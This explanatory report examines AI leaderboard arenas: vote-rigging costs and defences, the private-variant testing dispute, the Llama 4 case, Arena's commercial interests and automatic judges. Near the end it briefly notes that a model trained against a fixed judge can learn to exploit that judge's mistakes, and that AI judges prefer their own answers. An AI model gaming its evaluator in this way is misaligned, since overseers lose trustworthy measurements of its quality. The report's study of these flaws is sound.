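A dishonest voter also has to wait for the chosen model to appear, which happens in only about one battle in a hundred on a site with many models. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes on battles between other models can help too, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together. In their simulations, a few hundred coordinated votes could improve a model's rank.

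These numbers apply to the leaderboard at the time. Arena's text leaderboard now has more battles per model, so moving a score by a given amount would take more votes. But it also has more than three times as many models, so neighbouring scores may be closer together. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any actual attempts to manipulate its ranking.

Defences mostly work by making dishonest voting more expensive. The team behind the simulations with leading models worked with Chatbot Arena's organisers and described the cost as

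accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + preparation

Without defences, almost all the cost would be preparation, which the team estimated at $440. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and voting limits, and was adding logins and further bot checks.

Requiring a login makes each account harder to create, especially if it needs its own phone number. An honest visitor usually has a phone number already. But people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous, so a login could change the mix of prompts as well as the number of dishonest votes.

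Limiting each account's actions forces a dishonest voter to obtain more accounts. The team suggests basing the limit on normal use, such as the median number of actions per user. A limit at the median would also restrict the more active half of honest users. A higher limit would restrict fewer of them but allow more abuse.

A site can also require users to solve a puzzle before each vote, or reject prompts it has seen before. The team estimated that preparing a new prompt for every action would cost a dishonest voter about $2.20 per action, or $2,200 for 1,000 actions, which is five times the cost without any defences. Rejecting repeated prompts works less well if a model's output contains a hidden marker, known as a watermark, that the voter can detect on any prompt. Honest people may also ask the same question as someone else, and a strict rule would discard their votes.

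Bot checks alone are not enough to keep out automated votes. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to Chatbot Arena and submitted a vote despite its protections. They voted only for ties to avoid favouring any model in the ranking.

Checking voting patterns can catch someone who favours one model and otherwise votes at random. It is much less effective against someone who follows the public ranking in all other battles, because those votes look normal. The team therefore tested a defence in which the site publishes slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who uses them to imitate honest voters makes detectable mistakes. Adding more noise made detection easier but also put more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

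Min and colleagues tested three defences in their own simulations:

- Suspending users who give the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the improvement in rank from one simple form of manipulation. Varying the responses would avoid it.
- A statistical test of each user's votes detected some strategies. Its detection rate fell to about 20% when a fifth of the votes followed normal preferences.
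- Discarding unlikely results reduced the effect of manipulation, but even the strictest version left the promoted model six or seven places higher under the most effective strategies.

The third defence would also distort the results of honest voting. Its strictest version discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the filter would discard every honest vote against it, and it would appear to win every new battle. The gap between their scores would grow, and a score that started too low would be hard to correct because many of that model's unexpected wins would not count.

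None of these defences would stop an organisation from paying large numbers of real people to vote for its model. These voters would have their own accounts and devices, and could write their own prompts. The limits on each account would still make this expensive, but a test that is applied to one voter at a time would be unlikely to distinguish them from ordinary visitors who like that model.

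## Claims of openness and coverage, and the dispute over private testing

An arena's ranking can mislead even if every voter is honest. The organisers decide which models enter, how often each one appears and which scores to publish, and the providers decide which versions of their models to submit. Outsiders can check these decisions only if the site publishes enough about them. The organisers of GenAI-Arena and Chatbot Arena both described their platforms as open. In 2025, researchers accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score.

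### What GenAI-Arena claims

Jiang and colleagues describe GenAI-Arena's aim as "a more democratic and accurate measure of model performance". They compare it with five earlier evaluation projects on six properties:

| | Images from text | Image editing | Video from text | Transparent human labels | Public voting | Tests AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
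| HEIM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| ImagenHub | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| VBench | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EvalCrafter | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GenAI-Arena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of GenAI-Arena's five rivals also have transparent labels. Each of the three tasks is covered by at least one rival, but no rival covers all three. Only GenAI-Arena has public voting, which is what makes it an arena, and only GenAI-Arena uses human choices to test AI models as judges.

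None of the five rivals in the table is an arena, so it can't show how GenAI-Arena compares with other arenas. Jiang and colleagues say no arena for image or video generation existed when they built theirs, which is plausible for February 2024. By the end of that year, Artificial Analysis also had a public image arena.

The site has 35 models, 16 for images, nine for editing and ten for video. All of them are open-source, so the ranking can help someone choose among freely available models but can't show how far they trail the leading commercial systems. "Open-source" is a loose description, because Playground.ai trained the leading image model, Playground V2.5, on a private dataset. Other people can run the model but can't repeat its training.

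Limiting the site to open models lets anyone with suitable hardware run the same models at the published settings and collect new votes on the results. With a commercial service, this is possible only while the provider keeps the same version available.

### What outsiders can recompute

"Public voting" describes who may vote, not what outsiders can see afterwards. The two sites differ considerably in what they publish.

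| | GenAI-Arena, 2024 | Arena, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 3,700, after filtering | "A fraction" of the data |
| Prompts | Included with the published votes | Included in some releases |
| Ranking method | Formulas and the standard software used | Complete code, in Arena-Rank |
| Models | All available to run | Many available only through their providers |
| Choice of pairs | Random, with battle counts for each pair | General rules, but no rate for each model |
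| Removed models | No list in the paper | Public list |

An outsider can calculate a ranking from GenAI-Arena's published votes but can't reproduce its October 2024 leaderboard, which used more than 9,000 votes. The published set also leaves out most of the sexual prompts, so its ranking could differ from the leaderboard's for reasons other than chance.

Arena's current policy says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public code and data. Outsiders can use these to check the method but not the exact scores. If the company published a random tenth of its votes, a margin of error of 3 points on the full data would grow to about 9.5 points on the sample. An auditor could then detect a score 50 points too high, but not one 5 points too high. If the company chose which votes to release, even a large error could go unnoticed.

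In an earlier version of the policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. Neither the current policy nor Arena's version of 30 April 2026 contains that promise.

Recomputing a ranking requires only the names of the two models in each battle and the result. Singh and colleagues gathered about 2 million public battles from 2023 and 2024, 90% of which did not include the prompts or answers. Readers can use such data to check the ranking's arithmetic, but not to see what voters asked about or whether they chose correct answers. Singh and colleagues also found that the organisers had removed battles involving unreleased models before publishing the data.

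### Counting the private variants

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a provider tests in an arena under a code name. Visitors vote on it as usual, and the site gives the score only to the provider. The provider can test several variants, release one and never disclose how the others did.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 providers. None of these records included the private variants, so the researchers wrote a program that visited Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. It collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. These questions kept its votes out of the ranking, and the program voted only for ties as a further precaution.

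The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested before it released its Llama 4 models. They attributed ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. In a smaller search of the arena for questions about images, they found 16 more from Meta.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence. Many companies build on Meta's published Llama models, and the resulting models may still give their name as Llama. An Nvidia model in the sample named both Nvidia and Meta, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave their name as ChatGPT. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were identified from between one and four answers each, while another 14 named Meta or Llama at least 23 times each. The evidence that Meta tested on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact total.

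The researchers had a stake in the result. Eight of the 13 work for the AI company Cohere or its research group, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete in the arena. The researchers disclose this and explain that they began the study when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena also had a stake in defending its ranking. In the later conference abstract, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta, but they say that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

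Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

Each side is partly right about the policy. Providers could read that the site tested unreleased models, but Arena said in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing text did not. A small laboratory could have read the rules without realising that it could submit ten versions at once. Cohere's tests do not show that access was equal before the study, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere had tested no private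 variants until it submitted these as part of their research.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result by chance alone. If a provider submits 27 equally good variants and each receives about 1,200 votes, each score will have a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The average overestimate would be about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50, so each additional variant adds less to it.

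This selection bias doesn't require anyone to cheat, and it also affects fixed metrics. A developer can run 27 versions of a model on the same 500 questions and publish the best result. Rerunning the chosen version on those questions would repeat its lucky score. An arena has an advantage because new visitors bring new prompts and cast votes that played no part in choosing the version.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can answer questions about images. They did not tell the organisers that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. (It gave the lower score as 1054.)

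The intervals extend about 21 points on each side, which implies a standard error of about 15 points for the difference between the copies. A gap of 17 points or more would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so Arena is right that the test found nothing unusual about its scoring. But the researchers' argument also applies to ordinary gaps, because a provider that saw both scores and published only 1069 would still benefit from the noise.

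The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version.

### How large the advantage is

In the second version of their paper, Singh and colleagues give two estimates of the advantage, apparently from the same simulation. A summary says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants. Testing more variants should produce a larger gain, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two rest on different assumptions.

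Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers chose to let the variants differ. The objection is strong because the simulation drew variants from a family with an average score of 1200, and a wider spread around that average would automatically produce a higher maximum. The simulation shows that selection raises the best score, but not how many points any real provider gained.

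Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants with that many votes each, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points. Their formula is

expected gain ≈ standard error × √(2 × ln N)

where N is the number of variants. This approximation is somewhat too high for 50 variants, and the exact calculation gives about 14 points. The two sides are therefore only a few points apart when the variants are equally good. Their larger disagreement is about variants that differ in quality.

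Suppose the 27 variants are not identical, and their true scores in the arena have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each measured score still has a standard error of 10. The variation in measured scores then combines both sources:

√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 points

The highest measured score will be about 45 points above the family's average. About 36 of those points will be a real advantage with the arena's voters, and the other 9 will be luck that new votes will tend to remove.

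Arena defended itself with this distinction. It argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its organisers said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is a good thing if testing helps models satisfy the preferences of millions of people. If arena voters want what other users want, releasing the variant they prefer benefits everyone.

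But the 36-point advantage was measured with these voters and prompts. A variant may gain it by being more accurate, or by writing the longer and more cheerful answers that tend to win votes. If a company needs a model to check contracts, the variant that won in the arena might be no better than the others, and could be worse. New arena votes can't show this, because they come from the same kind of test.

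Private testing also raises a question of fairness between providers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider with a slightly weaker family of models tested several variants and released the best, while a competitor submitted a single model from a stronger family. The weaker family ranked higher. The chosen variant's score could be correct if voters really did prefer it, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that its provider generally makes better models.

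### How quickly new votes correct a score

Arena also argued that the bias from luck soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes. How soon depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. If it keeps them and weights all votes equally, a lucky score that is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes has an expected error of 10 points after 2,000 new votes and 2 points after 18,000 new votes. If the site discards the old votes, the bias disappears at once, but the margin of error is wider until enough new votes arrive.

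In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would not have applied to a provider that tested exactly ten, even though choosing the best of ten can add 15 points to the score when the standard error is 10 points.

A broader rule took effect on 18 September 2025. According to Arena's changelog, the "preliminary" label applies to every model that the site tested anonymously before release, however many variants the provider submitted. But the public rule doesn't specify how many new votes a model needs to lose the label or whether earlier votes still count, so readers can't calculate how much bias may remain when the label disappears.

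### Unequal numbers of battles

Singh and colleagues also measured each model's sampling rate, meaning its share of the day's battles. The highest daily rate was 34% each for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

These rates come from small daily samples: 34 of 100 battles for OpenAI, 52 of 152 for Google and 5 of 151 for Reka. Using the highest daily rate also exaggerates differences, because a provider with many models and many days in the sample has more chances of an unusually high result. Still, chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as that between 34% and 3.3%.

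Showing some models more often can be reasonable. OpenAI's 34% came from GPT-4.5 on 28 February 2025, one day after the date in the model's name, when it had few votes. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Neither reason fully explains Google's figure, which came from a private variant called "enigma". This unreleased model took up about a third of the sampled battles, although visitors might expect the site to rank models they can use.

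Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give the provider more information about what visitors ask. They don't directly raise the score, especially since LMArena improved the weighting of pairs in July 2025.

### Who receives the prompts

Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to two models, so a provider that runs its own model can see every prompt that model receives. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models ran on another company's service had to rely on public data or ask the organisers for up to 20% of the data involving their models.

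The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Anyone can download an open-weight model, although its licence may restrict its use. Another 41 models, which have more permissive licences and which the researchers call fully open-source, received 8.9%.

Arena disputed an 8.8% share of the data for open-source models because that figure excluded open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena put the share at 40.9% for both kinds together. The paper's second version gives a combined 38.6%, so the remaining disagreement is small. About 60% of the data went to proprietary models by either count.

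Early access to prompts is useful because visitors often repeat them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations with Cohere's models. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates of others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including prompts with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9%.

A developer could train a model on December's prompts and see some of them again in January. This resembles contamination of a static benchmark, though on a smaller scale, since more than 90% of the earlier prompts did not return. LMArena's stricter limits on repeated prompts, introduced in July 2025, should reduce the benefit further, but developers would still gain an advantage from knowing what kinds of questions visitors like to ask.

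### Training on arena data

To estimate how useful this information is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere language model with 7 billion parameters. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, mathematics, programming and several languages. They trained all three versions for the same number of steps.

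The researchers then used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that the arena's organisers had selected from visitors' requests. Each version answered the prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

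The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%. With 500 prompts, that change is far too large to be chance. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that arena data helps models do well in the arena without making them better in general.

Arena objected that the 112% gain does not apply to Chatbot Arena scores because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways, so it doesn't guarantee that a change aimed at arena prompts would produce the same gain with human voters. The judge, GPT-4o, might reward a style learned from arena data more than people do.

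The experiment also can't show that the benefit is specific to the arena. Training on open-ended conversations from another site might have helped just as much. MMLU can't rule this out because its questions are multiple-choice, and a model could become much better at helping people write letters without scoring higher on them. A better comparison would have been to replace the arena data with conversations from another chat service and have people vote on the results.

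Even so, the experiment gives providers good reason to want the data. Cohere's researchers made only three versions and did not tune the training process, while a large provider could use more data and try many more combinations.

### Removed models

Chatbot Arena also decided which models stopped appearing in battles. Its public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues report that another 205 of the 243 public models were "silently deprecated", meaning they rarely appeared anymore and no announcement had been made. They counted a model as silently deprecated if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

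The figure of 205 appears to include models that were retired publicly. The researchers' breakdown by licence lists about 167 models removed silently and 38 removed officially, for a total of 205. The figure of 167 also fits their statement that 64% of silently removed models were open-weight or open-source. Even 167 silent removals would be more than two thirds of all the public models.

Some removals are unavoidable. A provider may shut down an old model, and a site that showed hundreds of models equally often would collect votes on new ones very slowly. A retired model can keep its place on the leaderboard, as Vicuna and the other models from 2023 have done, but its score comes from the prompts and opponents of an earlier period. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian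 would have gained from this change only if it was still in battles.

The researchers counted 88% to 89% of open-weight and open-source models as inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The site had officially retired about 30% of the proprietary models but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones, so developers of open models were less likely to learn from the public list that their models were inactive.

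The published rules made these retirement decisions hard to check. Once a model had 3,000 votes, the site could retire it if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. The rules did not define a series or specify which price to use when several companies hosted the same model. In its reply, Arena agreed to make retirements clearer, and it began listing them publicly on 15 June 2025.

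### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the arena had a score for "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version of Maverick that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta had customised the model for human preference and should have made this clearer. LMArena also said that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what it expected from providers. The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the downloadable version to the arena.

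More votes alone could not have solved this problem, because the experimental version had been tuned to please voters and would probably have kept its high score. That score may have been accurate as a measure of how well the experimental version did with arena voters, but readers could easily take it as a score for the model they were about to download.

The published battles let outsiders see how the model had won. It fell in the ranking after the adjustment for emoji and tone, which suggests that its style had won it some votes. A benchmark with an answer key would not have rewarded that style, but it also would not have measured any real improvement in how pleasant the model was to use.

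LMArena said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion. Under the current rules, a provider that wants a score before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the score if the released model differs, or if the provider withdraws access within 30 days.

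These rules address the mismatch in the Llama 4 case. They do not stop a provider from tuning a model to please arena voters, as long as it releases the same model to the public. They also rely partly on trusting the provider, because outsiders can't inspect a proprietary model to confirm that it hasn't changed.

### How the rules compare with the recommendations

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them fully.

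| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the scores of unreleased models to the provider only |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
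| Choose the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the provider can't pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. A provider can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time. The first recommendation would end this difference. However, if every poor result became public, developers might stop testing early versions, and visitors would lose the chance to try them.

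Arena could instead publish the number of variants tested alongside the released model's score. Readers could then tell whether the model was the only version tested or the best of 27, and allow for selection in the second case. Singh and colleagues ask for this disclosure too. It would reveal less about a company's unfinished work than publishing every score.

The current policy also limits the amount of private testing on the site. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

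The policy has become less specific in some respects. The April 2026 version stated that Arena might show new or leading models more often, and that a provider could choose a system prompt for its public model. The current version omits both statements. It still allows adjustments to how often models appear, and it doesn't forbid providers' system prompts, so readers can't tell whether Arena's practice has changed or only its description.

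### Arena as a company

In September 2025, a few months after becoming a company, LMArena introduced a paid service called AI Evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). AI developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026.

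Investors have also put about $450 million into the company. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a $1.7 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised $200 million more at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

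When LMArena announced its first large investment, it promised to remain neutral and open. But the company now earns money from some of the providers it ranks. Sacra, which analyses private companies, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts in their evaluations, so the company earns more when they test more. If paid evaluations include private variants, a strict limit on variants would reduce its income.

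A conflict of interest does not mean that Arena has favoured its customers, and none of these reports gives an example of a payment changing a rank. Arena has a strong commercial reason to keep its rankings credible, since its service would be worth much less if developers stopped trusting them. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, but with the complete votes and a list of paying customers, they could check whether customers' models appeared more often, faced different opponents or lost fewer votes to the filters.

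## Automatic judges checked against votes, and signals beyond the vote

Researchers can also use an arena's published votes to test metrics. They apply a metric to the two outputs in a battle and check whether it picks the one the visitor picked. They mostly test automatic judges this way, which are AI models that predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Unlike FID and similar formulas, a judge can take the prompt as input and compare two individual pictures.

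In 2024, GenAI-Arena tested how often automatic judges agree with its visitors' votes. The test dataset, GenAI-Bench, contains the roughly 3,700 votes left after filtering, and the judge chooses among the same four options as the visitor. GPT-4o did best, matching 49.19% of the votes on average, while random answers matched 25.47%. No judge could have matched every vote, since the paper considers some of them debatable or wrong, and the choice between "tie" and "both are bad" depends partly on how strict the visitor is.

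### From grading to comparing

Newer results on GenAI-Bench look much better, partly because the task is easier. In GenArena, an automatic ranking of image models from February 2026, Li and colleagues count only which of two outputs the visitor preferred, so guessing is right 50% of the time instead of about 25%. They tested each judge by having it grade the outputs separately and by having it compare them.

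| Judge | Images | Image editing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, grading | 49.1% | 73.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, comparing | 60.5% | 83.9% | 73.3% |
| UnifiedReward, grading | 64.2% | 81.5% | 69.1% |
| UnifiedReward, comparing | 67.0% | 82.5% | 78.6% |

Qwen3-VL 8B is a small, freely available model that can interpret images, and UnifiedReward is a version of it trained to predict preferences. Qwen3-VL did no better than chance when it graded images one at a time, but gained about 11 percentage points on each task when it compared them instead. Chatbot Arena's organisers had asked people to compare rather than grade for a similar reason.

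Comparing also made the judge more consistent. Li and colleagues ran it five times on the same GenAI-Bench inputs and measured how well its answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for grading and 0.86 for comparing.

They also report that switching to comparison let open models beat leading commercial ones such as GPT-5. On another test, one open model reached 87.2% and GPT-5 reached 75.5%. But GPT-5 was grading while the open model was comparing, so the result is weak evidence of which is the better judge.

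GenArena uses 6,086 prompts for editing and combining images. A larger version of Qwen3-VL judges each pair of outputs in both orders, which helps to cancel any preference for the first picture, and it has to pick a winner. Elo then turns the results into a ranking. For basic editing, GenArena's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with LMArena's January 2026 ranking across the 11 models in both. The largest disagreement was over OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which the judge placed fifth of the 11 and LMArena's voters placed ninth.

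The correlation fell to 0.80 for edits that require reasoning and 0.50 for prompts that combine several pictures. The judge may be worse at these tasks, but the drop could also arise because Li and colleagues compared all three kinds of task with the same LMArena ranking. A model's rank for ordinary edits may differ from its rank for combining pictures.

On a common set of editing prompts, comparing outputs gave a correlation of 0.86, while grading them gave 0.36. This gap probably overstates the benefit of comparing, because Li and colleagues took most of the grades from three earlier papers, and differences in how each team ran the models or the judge could have lowered the correlation for grading.

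### Correcting a judge with human rankings

Unlike GenArena, whose judge is given no human votes, *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses votes to decide how far to trust its judge on each prompt. Its data come from K-Sort Arena, where people rank four outputs at once. It keeps 500 image prompts and 300 video prompts, each with its four outputs and one person's ranking.

To test a new model, they run it on one of these prompts and ask the judge to rank all five outputs. Because a person has already ranked four of them, they can check the judge's order for those four. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0.8 if the judge swaps two neighbours and −1 if it reverses the whole order. The new model's estimated strength then becomes

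w × (estimate after the judge's ranking) + (1 − w) × (estimate before it)

with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−κρ)), where κ is a constant that sets how strongly w depends on ρ. If the judge disagrees with the person about the four older outputs, its opinion of the fifth counts for less. It never counts for nothing, however. Even when the judge's order is unrelated to the person's (ρ = 0), w is one half.

The method also chooses the prompts and opponents likely to be most informative, so it doesn't need to run the new model on all 500 prompts. In most cases, fewer than 90 runs gave results consistent with K-Sort Arena's ranking.

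Part of that agreement comes from how the votes were filtered. Before testing, the researchers removed votes whose order differed too much from the overall leaderboard, to exclude mistakes and unusual tastes, so a judge checked against the remaining votes will tend to reproduce the leaderboard. The correction also assumes that if a judge is right about four older pictures, it is right about the new one. This may not hold if the new model's pictures have an unfamiliar style.

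### Judges that use what they are judging

Unlike a picture, a website or game may look fine but fail at the first click. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a study mostly by Arena staff, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave judges a record of an AI agent trying out each page. The agent took up to 30 actions, such as clicking buttons and typing in boxes.

They tested this on 6,858 battles between AI-built web pages from Code Arena. They left out ties, pages that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code, and kept only battles in which the voter had spent between one and ten minutes on the pages, so the votes are probably more careful than average.

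With only the code, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes. This rose to 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the agent's record. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not benefit from the extra inputs. A small model that the researchers trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached about 70%, and it did nearly as well without seeing the code.

The agent's record helped more when the question was whether something worked. In a separate test, the researchers collected 412 requirements for games, mostly from users' complaints. One example is that the player must be able to stand on platforms. GPT 5.6 Sol recognised 63.0% of the broken features from the code and 71.1% when it could play the game. It recognised just over 90% of the working features either way. The reported overall accuracy of 81.6% weights broken and working features equally. Since 323 of the 412 were broken, the model judged about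 76% of all requirements correctly.

### Matching votes and matching rankings

A judge that matches only about 70% of votes may still be close to the best possible. Suppose 70% of visitors would prefer the first of two pages. A judge that always picked the page the majority preferred would match 70% of individual votes, and two visitors chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

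Many of the judge's mistakes also cancel out in a ranking. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y in 60% of battles, and a judge matches each vote 65% of the time, whichever model won. The judge then chooses X in

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of battles. X still leads, and with 5,000 battles the result is very unlikely to be chance. But its lead has shrunk from 70 points to 21, so a judge can get the order right and the scores wrong.

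Judging more battles doesn't help if the judge's mistakes favour one model. A study by Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, that model would choose them in 68% when acting as the judge, making a losing model appear to win.

An automatic judge can also misorder models of similar quality and still have a high rank correlation with the votes. Most rankings include some models that are much better than others, and ordering these easy pairs correctly raises the correlation. A correlation that depends mainly on such pairs is of little help to a developer choosing between the top two models.

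### Scores before the votes arrive

Arena has used its own votes to train a judge since July 2026. Its AutoEval system gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour, while votes take days to accumulate. Arena trained a reward model, which gives a single output a score for how much people would like it, on millions of votes. It then tests a new model in four steps:

1. It samples real battles, each with a prompt and two answers.
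2. It has the new model answer the same prompt and puts this answer in place of one of the originals.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. It adds these probabilities to the human votes on other models and calculates arena scores in the usual way.

For instance, if the new answer scores one unit higher than its opponent, it gets 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% of a win. A judge that had to name a winner would give it a whole win, even though more than a quarter of voters would disagree. Over many battles, this would exaggerate the gap between the models. Fractions of a win avoid this problem if they are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 73% chance of winning win about 73% of the time.

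Arena tested the system by training the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applying it to models released later. The rank correlation with later human votes was above 0.98, and most of the reward model's scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the vote-based scores. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.98 would still allow a typical error of about two places in the ranking.

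Across more than 40 test models, AutoEval chose the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. By comparison, detecting a 10-point gap from direct votes takes about 12,700 votes. AutoEval is less useful for ordering neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which are often less than 10 points apart.

### Why a judge may fail on newer models

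AutoEval's test covers models from about three months after the last training votes, and a judge may become less accurate over time. Arena says this may happen because users' idea of a good answer changes and because better models make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving subtler differences than those the judge learned from. For example, a judge trained when many pictures had deformed hands might learn to rely on hands, which would not help it choose between two pictures with perfect hands.

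Developers can also train a model to score well with an automatic judge. In October 2026, Arena described a training method that combines 5 million of its votes with written criteria, and reported that it moved the image model FLUX.2-dev up to second place in the live ranking. In this case, training on old votes also helped the model win new ones. But a model trained against a fixed judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as LAFITE probably did with CLIP, and the judge's own scores are then unlikely to reveal the problem.

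Human votes remain the check on both kinds of failure. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once it has enough votes. It also suggests a safer use for AutoEval in picking the most promising versions from a large pool before people test them.

### Why agents need more than a vote

Voting works poorly for the long tasks that AI agents carry out. In November 2026, a typical coding task with Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting took an hour and cost $33.11, according to Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). A battle would require a second agent to do the same work, and the voter would have to inspect two sets of files. A voter who looked only quickly could easily miss a deleted file or a test that never ran.

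An agent's work also depends on how the user responds to it. Someone may ask for a budget spreadsheet, notice a missing column and ask the agent to add it. If two agents made different mistakes, the user would need to hold two separate conversations. Comparing two agents is still possible for some tasks, and *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that operate a computer.

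Agent Arena instead assigns one randomly chosen model to each session and measures what happens. According to Arena, its first ranking used five signals.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise or complaint | Whether messages with praise outnumber those with complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it |
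| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one fails |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist |

Arena also records file downloads, which numbered more than 50,000 in one week, but they are not one of the five signals. A download shows that a user wanted the file, but the user may later find it useless.

For each signal, Arena calculates

effect of a model = average result in its sessions − average result across all models

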